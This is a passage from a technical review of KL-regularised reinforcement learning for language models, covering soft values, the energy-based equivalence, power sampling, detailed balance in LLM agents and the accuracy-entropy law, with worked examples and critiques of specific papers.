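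Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what RLVR can achieve. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems in repeated sampling, and the tuned model solved 19, all of them among the 23. The formula supports only a very weak version of this conclusion. The target distribution can't contain a response to which the reference model gives zero probability, but language models give almost no text a probability of exactly zero. If the formula described real training, RLVR would make some very rare solutions easy to find and so expand the set of problems that a model can solve in practice. The observed bound is a limit of current training methods, and Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration might lift it.

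Other teams have seen the same decline. Dang and colleagues report that when a half-billion-parameter model trains on grade-school mathematics, pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises, in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *The Choice of Divergence* calls the frequent drop in pass@k under RLVR a central paradox of the field.

*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), by contrast, reports that its tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B stayed well ahead of their base models as k grew. It interprets this as a sign of new reasoning patterns. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap narrowed. However, these curves stop at k = 16, and most of Yue and colleagues' curves cross at larger k, so both sets of measurements could be right.

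## 2021–2026: turning a score on whole responses into next-token probabilities

The models Yue and colleagues measured were far from π*, even on their training prompts. π* is hard to match partly because it assigns probabilities to finished responses, while a language model generates one token at a time. The reward arrives only after the last token, so sampling from π* requires token probabilities that account, at every step, for how the response might end.

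### The soft value of a prefix

Let s be a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far. Its soft value is

V(s) = β·log E_ref[ exp(r/β) | s ]

where the average covers all the ways the reference model might finish the response. Before the first token, V is β·log Z(x). After the last token, it is the reward itself.

To find the probability that π* gives to a prefix, add up π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β)/Z over all responses that start with it. The sum is π_ref(s)·exp(V(s)/β)/Z, where π_ref(s) is the reference model's probability of reaching s. Dividing this expression for a prefix with one more token by the same expression for the prefix alone gives

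π*(token|s) = π_ref(token|s)·exp( (V(s+token) − V(s))/β )

A token gains probability if it raises the soft value and loses probability if it lowers that value. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response cancels the intermediate soft values and gives the original formula for π*.

In the four-response example, suppose A and C both begin with "Let", and B and D both begin with "Suppose". At β = 1:

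| Choice | Reference probability | Soft value before | Soft value after | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" | 0.900 | 0.449 | 0.453 | 0.903 |
| "Suppose" | 0.100 | 0.449 | 0.416 | 0.097 |
| A, after "Let" | 0.333 | 0.453 | 1 | 0.576 |
| C, after "Let" | 0.667 | 0.453 | 0 | 0.424 |
| B, after "Suppose" | 0.300 | 0.416 | 1 | 0.538 |
| D, after "Suppose" | 0.700 | 0.416 | 0 | 0.462 |

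The probability of A is 0.903 × 0.576 = 0.520, as before. The first token's probabilities hardly change, because both openings lead to a correct answer about equally often, so almost all of the tilt happens at the second token.

Now suppose A and B share the first token instead. That token has a soft value of 1 and the other first token has 0, so the probability of the shared token rises from 0.33 to 0.572, while the probabilities for the second token stay the same. A model that adjusted each token only for the reward arriving with it would change nothing, because A and B get the same reward, and it would still answer correctly 33 per cent of the time.

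The soft value can be much higher than the average reward. After "Let", the reference model's average reward is 0.333, but the soft value is 0.453 at β = 1 and 0.890 at β = 0.1. As β shrinks, the soft value approaches the best reward still within reach, which makes it hard to estimate from samples. A prefix with a one-in-a-million chance of a correct ending has a soft value of 0.31 at β = 0.05, but a sample of a hundred endings will almost certainly contain no correct one and give an estimate of zero.

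### A one-to-one mapping

An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, makes its probabilities add to one at every token, while an energy-based model does so only once, over all responses. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that the two kinds of model correspond one to one.

Write r(s,y) for the reward for adding token y to prefix s, and q(s,y) for the raw score that a network gives to y before turning its scores into probabilities. To convert an energy-based model whose negative energy is the sum of the r's, set

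q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(s+y), with V(s) = log Σ_y exp(q(s,y))

and leave out V(s+y) when y ends the response. The calculation starts at the last possible token and works backwards. The resulting autoregressive model gives every response exactly the same probability as the energy-based one. To go the other way, subtract V(s+y) from q(s,y). A reward that only comes at the end fits too, with r set to zero at all earlier tokens. In this notation β is 1 and log π_ref is part of r. Taking it out again gives the soft-value formula above.

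The equation for q is a case of the soft Bellman equation, which underlies the robot policies of Haarnoja and colleagues. Solving it generally takes repeated approximation, because an agent can return to the same state. A growing text never returns to an earlier state, so a single pass from the last token back to the first solves the equation. Blondel and colleagues derive the equation from the chain rule of probability alone.

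*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) had already connected the response level to the token level for preference training. Standard RLHF algorithms work on tokens, whereas the derivation of DPO treats the whole response as one action. The phrase "secretly a Q-function" in the paper's subtitle means that a language model's token scores already play the role of q. Blondel and colleagues extend the idea from preference training to the two model classes in general.

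The mapping is efficient to compute in only one direction. Reading r off an autoregressive model takes time proportional to response length times vocabulary size. Computing q from r takes time exponential in the length, because computing V requires summing over every possible continuation. Dai and Du describe autoregressive models as replacing these intractable sums with learned estimates.

### What the equivalence implies for training

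Blondel and colleagues also prove that both kinds of model have the same lowest achievable loss when fit to the same examples by maximum likelihood. This bears on a dispute about teacher forcing, the ordinary practice of training a language model to predict each token from the true earlier tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that it makes models bad at planning ahead. Blondel and colleagues reply that a model at the minimum of the loss already has the right V built into its scores, so failures to plan must come from not reaching the minimum.

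This is correct as a point about the objective. But the proof assumes functions that can fit anything, in effect a table with an entry for every prefix, while the critics object to what networks actually learn. Blondel and colleagues concede that q has to both score the next token and summarise all possible futures, using a network whose only input is the tokens so far.

Their experiments are small enough to compute everything exactly. One setting has a vocabulary of 8 and sequences of 4 tokens, giving 4,096 possible sequences. The other has a vocabulary of 4 and sequences of 8 tokens, giving 65,536. They trained Transformers with 3,633 or 76,609 parameters in both forms. The two losses stayed close together throughout training and converged to the same minimum, and applying the mapping made the two models' scores agree. However, the larger network has more parameters than there are sequences,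 so it could come close to memorising the score of every sequence, which no real language model could do. The models also learned from a known distribution rather than from a reward, so the experiments test the equivalence for ordinary training but not for reinforcement learning.

Blondel and colleagues describe KL-penalised reinforcement learning as distillation, in which an autoregressive model learns to reproduce an energy-based one. If every token score is within ε of its correct value, the KL divergence between the two models is at most 2Tε in either direction, where T is the maximum response length in tokens. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 20 nats, which guarantees very little.

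Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, tightens the bound per token from 2ε to ε²/2, which gives 0.05 nats in the same case. Small errors in the token scores therefore have a smaller effect than the published bound suggests.

The harder condition is that ε covers every possible prefix, including ones the model never reaches. In the experiments, when the target distribution put nearly all its probability on one sequence, the KL went to zero but the largest score error did not. Blondel and colleagues also cite a theorem that some Transformer can make ε arbitrarily small, but the Transformer's width has to grow with the vocabulary, and the theorem doesn't show that training would find it.

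### What a network can compute

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) show in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that a standard language model can't represent a distribution whose next-token probabilities take more than polynomial time to compute, because the model spends only polynomial time on each one. More data and longer training don't remove this limit unless the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

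A prompt might list constraints on 100 yes-or-no variables that exactly one assignment satisfies. The reference model picks yes or no with equal probability for each variable, and the reward is 1 for the right assignment and 0 otherwise. As in the cryptographic case that Parshakova and colleagues raised, an answer is easy to check. The right assignment has a reference probability of about 8·10⁻³¹. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies its odds by about 22,000, which leaves its probability negligible. At β = 0.01, the target multiplies them by about 3·10⁴³ and gives the right assignment practically every time. But getting even the first variable right requires working out its value in the solution, and nobody knows an efficient method that works for all such puzzles.

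How hard the target is to match depends on the strength of the tilt. At β = 0.1, the tilt is so weak that a model could match the target very closely by guessing at random. The model has to solve the puzzle only when the tilt is strong enough to make the answer likely.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a limit for the yes-or-no filters that Khalifa and colleagues used. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, there is an efficient language model and an efficient test for which no efficient language model can produce every one of the first model's responses that pass the test and no others. This holds even if the new model doesn't have to produce those responses in the right proportions.

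This is consistent with Blondel and colleagues' result, since their conversion from energies to tokens takes exponential time. They show that predicting the next token doesn't rule out planning in principle. Lin and colleagues show that some targets can't be fit, however good the training method. Neither result settles whether a particular model can learn the target for competition mathematics, because the hardness results concern the worst case as texts get longer.

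Writing out intermediate steps helps reasoning models somewhat, because it gives them more computation before they commit to an answer. Lin and colleagues point out that scoring a given answer with such latent-variable models takes much more computation, because its probability is now a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it.

### Sampling from the target without training

One can also do the computation when the question arrives, instead of building the soft values into a network's weights. Rejection sampling does this exactly but throws away whole responses. Sequential Monte Carlo selects earlier, while responses are still incomplete. It runs many partial responses, called particles, in parallel. After each token or block, it weights each particle by how much its estimated soft value has risen, then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, which copies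 promising prefixes and drops poor ones.

In the version of the example where A and B share an opening, about 33 of 100 particles start with that opening. At β = 1, exact soft values multiply those particles' weights by 2.718 relative to the rest. After resampling, about 57 of the 100 particles have the opening, which matches its probability under π*.

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues learn twist functions, which estimate exp(V/β). With exact twist functions, the method matches the token-level formula. Otherwise, the final weights correct the error, though this may take a huge number of particles, and many of those that survive resampling may be copies of one ancestor.

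The method can also be used to measure how far a trained model is from π*. The particle weights give an estimate of Z whose logarithm is too low on average. Given an exact sample from the target, Zhao and colleagues also obtain an upper bound on log Z. The penalised reward divided by β, J(π)/β, equals log Z minus KL(π‖π*), so subtracting it from these bounds gives an estimate of the remaining distance. Zhao and colleagues also use such bounds to measure the forward KL.

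Markov chain Monte Carlo keeps one complete response and revises it repeatedly. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, the sampler picks a random position, regenerates the rest of the response, and decides whether to keep the change. If π_ref writes the new ending and the lengths are equal, its probabilities cancel and the sampler accepts with probability

min( 1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) )

The rule always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a decline. In the long run, it makes each switch between two responses as frequent as its reverse (physicists call this detailed balance), and the chain visits responses in proportion to their probabilities under π*. The number of steps needed to reach these proportions can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

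### Sharpening without a reward

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses such a chain without a separate reward. Its target is the base model's distribution raised to a power, π_ref(y|x)^α, with α = 4 in the main experiments. This target fits the formula for π* if β = 1/(α − 1), here 1/3, and the reward is log π_ref(y|x), which is higher for responses the base model is more likely to produce.

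This differs from lowering the temperature, which raises each next-token probability to a power separately. Karan and Du illustrate the difference with two-token sequences, but their probabilities add up to only 0.9, so the numbers here are adjusted. Suppose one opening leads to a single text with probability 0.40, and the other leads to two texts with probability 0.30 each. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 weights the openings by 0.40⁴ and 0.60⁴, which gives the first a probability of 16 per cent. The power distribution weights them by 0.40⁴ and 0.30⁴ + 0.30⁴, which gives the first a probability of 61 per cent. It favours openings that lead to one very likely text over openings that lead to many less likely ones. In 2026 work summarised in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), Ji and colleagues write the exact next-token probabilities as the low-temperature ones times a factor for the quality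 of the possible continuations, which is the soft-value formula again.

The sampler builds a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block it makes ten attempts to regenerate the text from a random earlier position, at a temperature of 1/4. Karan and Du compared it with versions of the same models tuned by GRPO on mathematics problems. The scores are percentages correct on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (science questions):

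| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
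| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On mathematics, power sampling closes about 86 per cent of the gap between each Qwen model and its GRPO version. Low temperature alone closes 67 per cent of that gap for the mathematics model and 54 per cent for the other, so a user could get much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning here by changing one setting.

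The wins over GRPO are less impressive than they look. HumanEval has only 164 problems. The GRPO models were trained on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show how power sampling would do against reinforcement learning on code. The biggest margin, 59.8 points for Phi-3.5-mini, is a poor guide to how power sampling compares with reinforcement learning done well, because that GRPO run gained almost nothing on mathematics and made programming worse.

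Power sampling also takes much more compute than ordinary sampling. With ten attempts per block, it generates about 10·T/(4·192) times as many tokens for a response of length T. The factor is 8.84 for the average MATH500 response of 679 tokens and 40 at the limit of 3,072 tokens. Karan and Du compare the compute to that of one pass of GRPO training over a dataset of the same size, but the extra sampling is repeated for every question, whereas training is done once.

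Accuracy levelled off at about ten attempts per block, but this doesn't show that the chain had reached its target distribution, since a slow chain can appear to have converged long before it has.

Several teams have since reduced the computation required. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the chain with sequential Monte Carlo, runs 7 to 40 times faster, and matches or beats the original on 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *Sample Where You Struggle* concentrates its revisions on positions where the model's next-token entropy is high. It also describes a method by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues that multiplies the power distribution by an external reward. This restores a tilt like that of π*, but applies it to a sharpened distribution.

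### Does reinforcement learning only reweight the base model?

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up subtitled "Cutting at Decision Points", cites growing evidence that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model on reasoning it already found likely. Karan and Du's scores fit that view, because they show that the base model's probabilities contain enough information to find many of the answers that GRPO finds, at least for these models and benchmarks. This result is stronger evidence about base models than about what GRPO does.

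The power distribution differs from the target of RLVR, even when the two give equal scores, because it raises the probability of likely responses whether or not they are correct. In the four-response example, α = 4 gives the wrong answer C 94 per cent of the probability and cuts the chance of a correct answer from 33 per cent to 6 per cent. It also raises the ratio of A's probability to B's from 10:1 to 10,000:1, whereas a 0-or-1 reward leaves that ratio unchanged. The two targets give similar scores only where likely responses tend to be correct.

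Karan and Du also found that GRPO's responses cluster where the base model's likelihood is highest, more tightly than the power samples do. A tilt by correctness could produce some of this clustering if correct responses are more likely than wrong ones under the base model. Their histogram can't show whether GRPO does more than tilt by correctness, because it doesn't separate correct and wrong responses.

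The results are less favourable on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the same sampler on Qwen3-4B-Base with AIME competition problems. On the 30 problems from 2025, the sampler scored 13.75 per cent, compared with 9.58 for ordinary sampling and 13.33 for greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token each time. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the sampler scored 10.00 per cent, the same as ordinary sampling and below greedy decoding at 11.11.

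The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. Repetition is a predictable side effect, because a model that has started to repeat itself gives each further repeat a high probability. Restricting the revisions to positions that a classifier selected didn't help either. It left accuracy at 9.84 per cent and lowered pass@16 from 30.00 to 24.17 per cent. These results come from one small model on 120 problems, but they suggest that likelihood is no longer a good guide to correctness when the base model rarely succeeds.

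Even a perfect match with some reweighted distribution would not show how much the model had learned. The inversion behind DPO shows that any tuned model is a reweighting of its reference model if both can produce the same responses. In the puzzle with 100 variables, the target at β = 0.01 is just reweighted coin flips, but a model that could sample from it quickly would have learned to solve the puzzle.

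## December 2025: an energy landscape for self-correction and reasoning

Tan and Hong argue that a tuned model satisfies detailed balance when it rereads its own answer and writes a new one, even though it lacks the acceptance rule that guarantees detailed balance in Metropolis–Hastings sampling. They argue that this property helps explain why repeated self-correction settles on good answers. In the second half of their paper, they apply the formula for π* to RLVR and claim to derive a measured relationship between accuracy and entropy.

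### Measuring detailed balance in agents

The property first turned up in an experiment. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, treat an agent as a chain of states. The agent puts its current state f into a prompt, the model responds, and the agent reads the next state g off the response. Write T(g|f) for the probability of moving from f to g. Detailed balance holds if some function V of the states, called a potential, satisfies

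log( T(g|f) / T(f|g) ) = V(f) − V(g)

for every pair. (This V is not the soft value of a prefix, which has the same letter.) If the chain can get from any state to any other, the share of time it spends in state s over the long run is then proportional to exp(−V(s)), so V is an energy.

One test doesn't require estimating V. The differences in potential cancel around a closed loop of states, so the product of the transition probabilities must be the same in both directions. A chain fails the test if it is more likely to go from A to B to C and back to A than to follow the same loop in reverse.

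In the main task, the model sees a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and has to produce another such word. Song and colleagues collected 20,000 generations from each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 Nano produced 645. GPT-5 Nano's data contained 140 loops of three words, and the two directions around these loops agreed to within sampling error.

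Claude's data can't really test the idea. Apart from one-way moves out of BUZZY and TURKEY, every transition led to or from ATTITUDE, so the two-way links formed no loops, and a network of two-way links without loops always satisfies detailed balance.

A second agent, which mixes several language models and prompts, looks for formulas that fit a dataset. It made 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. Here the team also fitted a value of V to each state and correlated the differences in V with the observed log-ratios. Such a fit produces some correlation even from noise, so they calculated a floor, by rewiring the transitions at random, and a ceiling, by simulating a chain that satisfies detailed balance exactly:

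| Task | Pairs of states | Floor | Measured correlation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting, several models | 1,317 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Letters summing to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words in S, Qwen2.5-72B | 240 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Numbers with digit sum 15, Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Letter sum divisible by 10, Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
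| Meaningless states, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Meaningless states, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The last two rows are controls. The model predicts a number, and a program uses it as the seed for a random string, which becomes the next state.

The formula-fitting result is strong, and 620 loops in the same data support it. The other results are more mixed. The correlation for words in S is closer to the Qwen control than to its own ceiling, and two of the tasks have only 15 and 7 pairs. The correlations also use only pairs that the team observed in both directions. In the formula-fitting data, nearly 19,000 other pairs occurred in one direction only, mostly once, so they provide little evidence either way.

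Song and colleagues conjecture that detailed balance is a universal property of generation by language models. They leave open how training shapes the potential, and they do not compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. Tan and Hong try to fill that gap with theory.

### Two assumptions and a potential

They apply the formula for π* with f as the prompt and g as the response:

T(g|f) = π_ref(g|f)·exp(r(f,g)/β) / Z(f)

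Here π_ref is the pretrained model, and supervised fine-tuning and RLHF count as a single optimisation. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The reward is an improvement in quality, r(f,g) = h(g) − h(f), where h(s) is the quality of state s.
- The pretrained model satisfies π_ref(g|f)/π_ref(f|g) = p(g)/p(f), where p(s) is how common s is in the training data.

Taking the log-ratio of the two directions gives

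log( T(g|f)/T(f|g) ) = [r(f,g) − r(g,f)]/β + log( p(g)/p(f) ) − log Z(f) + log Z(g)

Reversing a transition flips the sign of its reward, so r(f,g) − r(g,f) = 2(h(g) − h(f)). Collecting the terms for each state gives the potential

V(s) = −2h(s)/β − log p(s) − log Z(s)

Tan and Hong print the first term as −h(s)/β, omitting the factor of 2. A potential still exists, so the theorem holds, but calculations with the printed version would give wrong answers.

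A different way of writing V makes it easier to interpret. Subtracting h(f) shifts the reward of every response to f equally, which leaves π* unchanged, so rewarding improvement yields exactly the same model as rewarding quality, r = h(g). Define M(f) = Σ π_ref(g|f)·exp(h(g)/β), summed over all next states g. Then Z(f) = exp(−h(f)/β)·M(f), and the chain's long-run distribution is

π(s) ∝ p(s)·exp(h(s)/β)·M(s)

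A state is common in the long run if it is common in the data, if it is good, or if good states are easy to reach from it.

The theorem depends mostly on its second assumption, which is equivalent to p(f)·π_ref(g|f) = p(g)·π_ref(f|g). This is detailed balance for the pretrained model. The theorem therefore shows that tuning with this kind of reward preserves a property the model already had. If h = 0, then Z = 1 and V = −log p, and the conclusion is the same as the second assumption. Tan and Hong identify h = 0 as the special case that Song and colleagues studied, so for those experiments the result to be explained is already one of the theory's assumptions.

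Tan and Hong defend the assumption by arguing that a pretrained model imitates its data, and that in the data, described coarsely enough, f followed by g is about as common as g followed by f. This seems fair for words in a list. It is much less convincing for drafts and corrections, which come in a fixed order, and self-correction is the application they develop.

The formula also covers only training prompts, and GPT-5 Nano's developers are unlikely to have trained it on this particular word game.

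Comparing the model before and after tuning would test the formula without the second assumption. Tuning multiplies T(g|f) by exp(h(g)/β)/M(f), so if it boosts one answer ten times as much as another from one starting state, it should do the same from every starting state.

### Convergence is not improvement

Tan and Hong derive several results about chains with detailed balance and interpret them as showing that self-correction moves towards better answers. A small example shows the problem with this interpretation.

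Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and the pretrained model writes a good one 20 per cent of the time, whatever the previous answer was. Let the gap in quality be 1 and β = 1. The weights are 0.2·e = 0.544 for good and 0.8 for bad, so each new answer from the tuned model is good 40 per cent of the time. The chance of a good answer is therefore 40 per cent after the first revision and stays there, which is an improvement if the chain started with a bad answer but a drop from 100 per cent if it started with a good one.

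The paper's convergence theorem states that the KL divergence from the chain's current distribution to its long-run distribution never rises. This holds for the chain that starts well, whose divergence falls from 0.90 nats to zero while its answers get worse.

The good answer also has the higher potential, by 0.39, although Tan and Hong write that lower potential generally goes with better performance. The reward outweighs the 4-to-1 odds against good answers only if β is below about 0.72. (With the printed V, the gap would be 1.39 and the long-run share of good answers 20 per cent, as if the reward had done nothing.)

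The convergence theorem holds for any Markov chain with a long-run distribution, whether or not the chain satisfies detailed balance. It shows that the chain's divergence from that distribution never increases, but this doesn't guarantee convergence, because the divergence may stay constant. For example, if a model always switches between the same two answers, a chain that starts at one of them alternates forever and its divergence stays at log 2.

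Gemini came close to doing this. Song and colleagues ran 100 ten-step chains from different starting words, some of them nonsense strings, and 99 of Gemini's chains reached ATTITUDE, after one step on average. Gemini went back and forth between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE, which made up 54 and 46 per cent of its valid outputs. The task encouraged this, since repeating the prompt word counted as a failure.

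The same example undermines Tan and Hong's suggestion that Claude and Gemini settle faster than the GPT model because they have a larger λ₂, which is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. Tan and Hong correctly prove that the average potential approaches its long-run value at least as fast as ρᵗ shrinks, where t is the number of steps and ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, leaving out the eigenvalue 1 that every transition matrix has.

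The paper doesn't calculate λ₂ for any model, and λ₂ is the wrong measure of convergence speed for a chain that alternates. A chain that alternates perfectly between two answers has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so λ₂ is 2, the largest value possible, yet ρ is 1 and the chain never settles. The paper's inequality bounds λ₂ only from above, so it could show that a chain is slow but not that it is fast.

Fast convergence isn't necessarily desirable, because the chain's state quickly stops depending on where it started. In the good-and-bad example, a good start makes no difference after one step.

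The last result bounds how long a chain takes to reach a set of low-potential states. If the average step from every state outside the set lowers V by at least some positive γ, the expected number of steps from f is at most (V(f) − V_min)/γ, where V_min is the lowest potential of any state. The proof is standard and sound, but it assumes steady downward drift, which is already most of the conclusion. A persuasive wrong answer can have a lower potential than all the revisions the model is likely to make. The average step from that answer then raises V, so no positive γ meets the condition, and the bound doesn't cover the case where self-correction gets stuck.

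In the example, the low-potential state is the bad answer. The theorem guarantees that a chain starting from the good answer will reach the bad one in at most 1.68 steps on average.

Song and colleagues' measurements also give little reason to equate low potential with quality. Every valid word in the letter-sum task is equally correct, so ATTITUDE has a low potential only because models tend to write it. For the formula-fitting agent, the team searched for an explicit expression for V based on each formula's structure. Among transitions with probability above 5 per cent, 70 per cent lowered this potential and 26 per cent raised it, but formulas with low potential did not necessarily fit the data better. The potential describes what the models tend to write next, and whether that is an improvement depends on how well the reward tracks correctness and how strong it is relative to the pretrained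 model's tendencies.

### The path from the reference model to the target

Tan and Hong ask how π changes during RLVR training. Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of an update by how much the weights change, while natural gradient ascent uses the change in the output distribution.

Suppose the model has a separately adjustable probability for every response to every prompt, the averages are exact, and the steps are infinitely small. Natural gradient ascent on J then becomes a continuous flow:

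d log π_t(y|x)/dt = r(x,y) − β·log( π_t(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − c_t(x)

where c_t(x) keeps the probabilities adding to one. To solve this, try π_t ∝ π_ref·exp(λ(t)·r). The log-ratio is then λ(t)·r plus a constant for each prompt, and matching the terms in r gives dλ/dt = 1 − βλ. Since λ starts at zero,

λ(t) = (1 − e^(−βt))/β

Training therefore moves along the tilted path described in the earlier sections, from the reference model towards the target at λ = 1/β. At β = 0.1, it covers half the distance in λ by t = 6.9 and 99 per cent by t = 46. How often a prompt appears in the data cancels out, so λ is the same for every prompt at any given time.

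As β shrinks to zero, λ(t) approaches t. So training without a penalty and stopping at time t gives exactly the target distribution for β = 1/t, which makes the penalty and early stopping interchangeable.

Gao and colleagues' experiments support this only in part, because runs with a penalty had the same gold score at a given KL as runs without one, but more proxy reward. If all the runs had stayed on the tilted path, they would have had the same proxy reward at a given KL, so at least some left it. This is unsurprising because PPO estimates ordinary gradients from samples and applies them to weights that all prompts share.

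### Accuracy as a measure of distance

With a 0-or-1 reward, accuracy is the only thing that changes along the path. Let R be the model's chance of a correct response to a given prompt, and R* the target's. Tan and Hong prove that

KL(π*‖π_λ) = R*·log(R*/R) + (1−R*)·log( (1−R*)/(1−R) )

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, which describe coins that land heads with probabilities R* and R. Comparing distributions over a huge number of responses reduces to comparing these two probabilities.

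Tan and Hong prove the identity by differentiating both sides with respect to λ and integrating, but there's a shorter proof. The KL divergence between any two distributions over responses is the sum of three parts: the divergence between their accuracies, the divergence between their distributions over correct responses (weighted by the first distribution's accuracy), and the same for wrong responses (weighted by its error rate). Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities along the path, so the second and third parts are zero. This proof also shows the identity holds between any two points on the path and in either direction.

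The direction of the KL divergence matters because Tan and Hong say the suboptimality gap, the amount by which a model falls short of the best possible J, reduces to this Bernoulli divergence. Their theorem puts the target first, but the gap they derive a few pages earlier is β·KL(π‖π*), with the model first.

Suppose the model is right 33 per cent of the time and the target 99 per cent. The divergence is 2.45 nats with the model first and 1.05 with the target first. Getting from 33 to 99 per cent takes β ≈ 0.189, so the true gap in J is 0.46, whereas the theorem's divergence would give 0.20. As β shrinks, the true gap approaches 0.67, the model's error rate, while β times the theorem's divergence approaches zero. Swapping R and R* in the theorem's formula corrects this.

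The short proof also shows a more serious limit. For a model off the path, the other two parts of the KL divergence aren't zero, and accuracy doesn't measure them. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, the model that always answers A has an accuracy of 100 per cent and the target has 99.99 per cent, so the Bernoulli divergence from the model to the target is about 0.0001 nats. The actual divergence is 0.095 nats, roughly a thousand times as much, because the model has lost the correct answer B. The identity assumes that training has preserved diversity, so we can't use it to check whether this is true.

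### The accuracy–entropy law

Tan and Hong want to explain a relationship that Cui, Zhang and colleagues reported in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems whose answers could be checked automatically. They set the KL penalty to zero by default. Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

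Plotted against each other, the two followed

R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on validation problems, H is the average entropy of the next-token distribution on training prompts, and a and b are coefficients fitted to each model and dataset. These two coefficients were enough to fit curves with more than 200 points. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm, PRIME, produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. At zero entropy the formula gives b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling on performance.

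They also fitted a and b to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and used the law to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. This is impressive, although accuracy changes much less after the early part of a run, which makes the rest easier to predict.

Cui and colleagues don't claim that the law is universal, and note that teams using other models or off-policy data saw different patterns. Work on controlling entropy directly also raises doubts. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that performance is best at an intermediate level of entropy, whereas the law predicts that lower entropy is always better. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) concludes from its theory that changes in entropy are not directly related to performance. The fitted curve probably describes how standard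 training runs behave without intervention, rather than a fixed relationship between entropy and accuracy.

For the mechanism, Cui and colleagues offer a theorem, credited to earlier work by Liu. A small natural gradient step of size η changes entropy by approximately

−η·Cov( log π, A )

where A is the advantage, or how much better an action is than the model's average. Entropy falls when the likely actions are also the good ones. The tilted path obeys the same rule exactly: dH/dλ = −Cov_λ(log π_λ, r). In the four-response example the covariance starts at −0.15, which accounts for the slight initial rise in entropy.

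Cui and colleagues tested the version of the theorem for ordinary policy gradients on Qwen2.5-7B. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, was higher for easy prompts than for hard ones, and rose and fell with how fast entropy declined. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that their estimate is distorted by an "unreasonable state-equivalence assumption". Still, it is hard to dispute that entropy falls when a model puts more probability on outputs that were already likely.

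### Does the law follow from the formula?

Tan and Hong claim that it does, under certain conditions. They argue that exp(KL(π*‖π_n)) is approximately a linear function of accuracy, where π_n is the model after n updates, and that this KL divergence is approximately the entropy of the next model, H(π_{n+1}), minus a constant. Together, these give accuracy as a constant minus a multiple of exp(H), which is the form of Cui and colleagues' law.

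Tan and Hong assume an average target accuracy of 1, so the target has to be perfect on every prompt. But tuning multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is finite for any β above zero, so no model that starts out imperfect has a perfect target. Setting β to exactly zero doesn't help, because their learning rate, e^(−βn)/β, is then infinite.

We could read the condition as "very close to 1". But the straight line depends on it. At R* = 1 the exponential of the Bernoulli divergence is exactly 1/R, which is close to the line 2 − R when R is near 1 (though not at R = 0.33, where the values are 3.03 and 1.67). For any R* below 1, the divergence near the target is approximately

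(R* − R)² / ( 2·R*·(1 − R*) )

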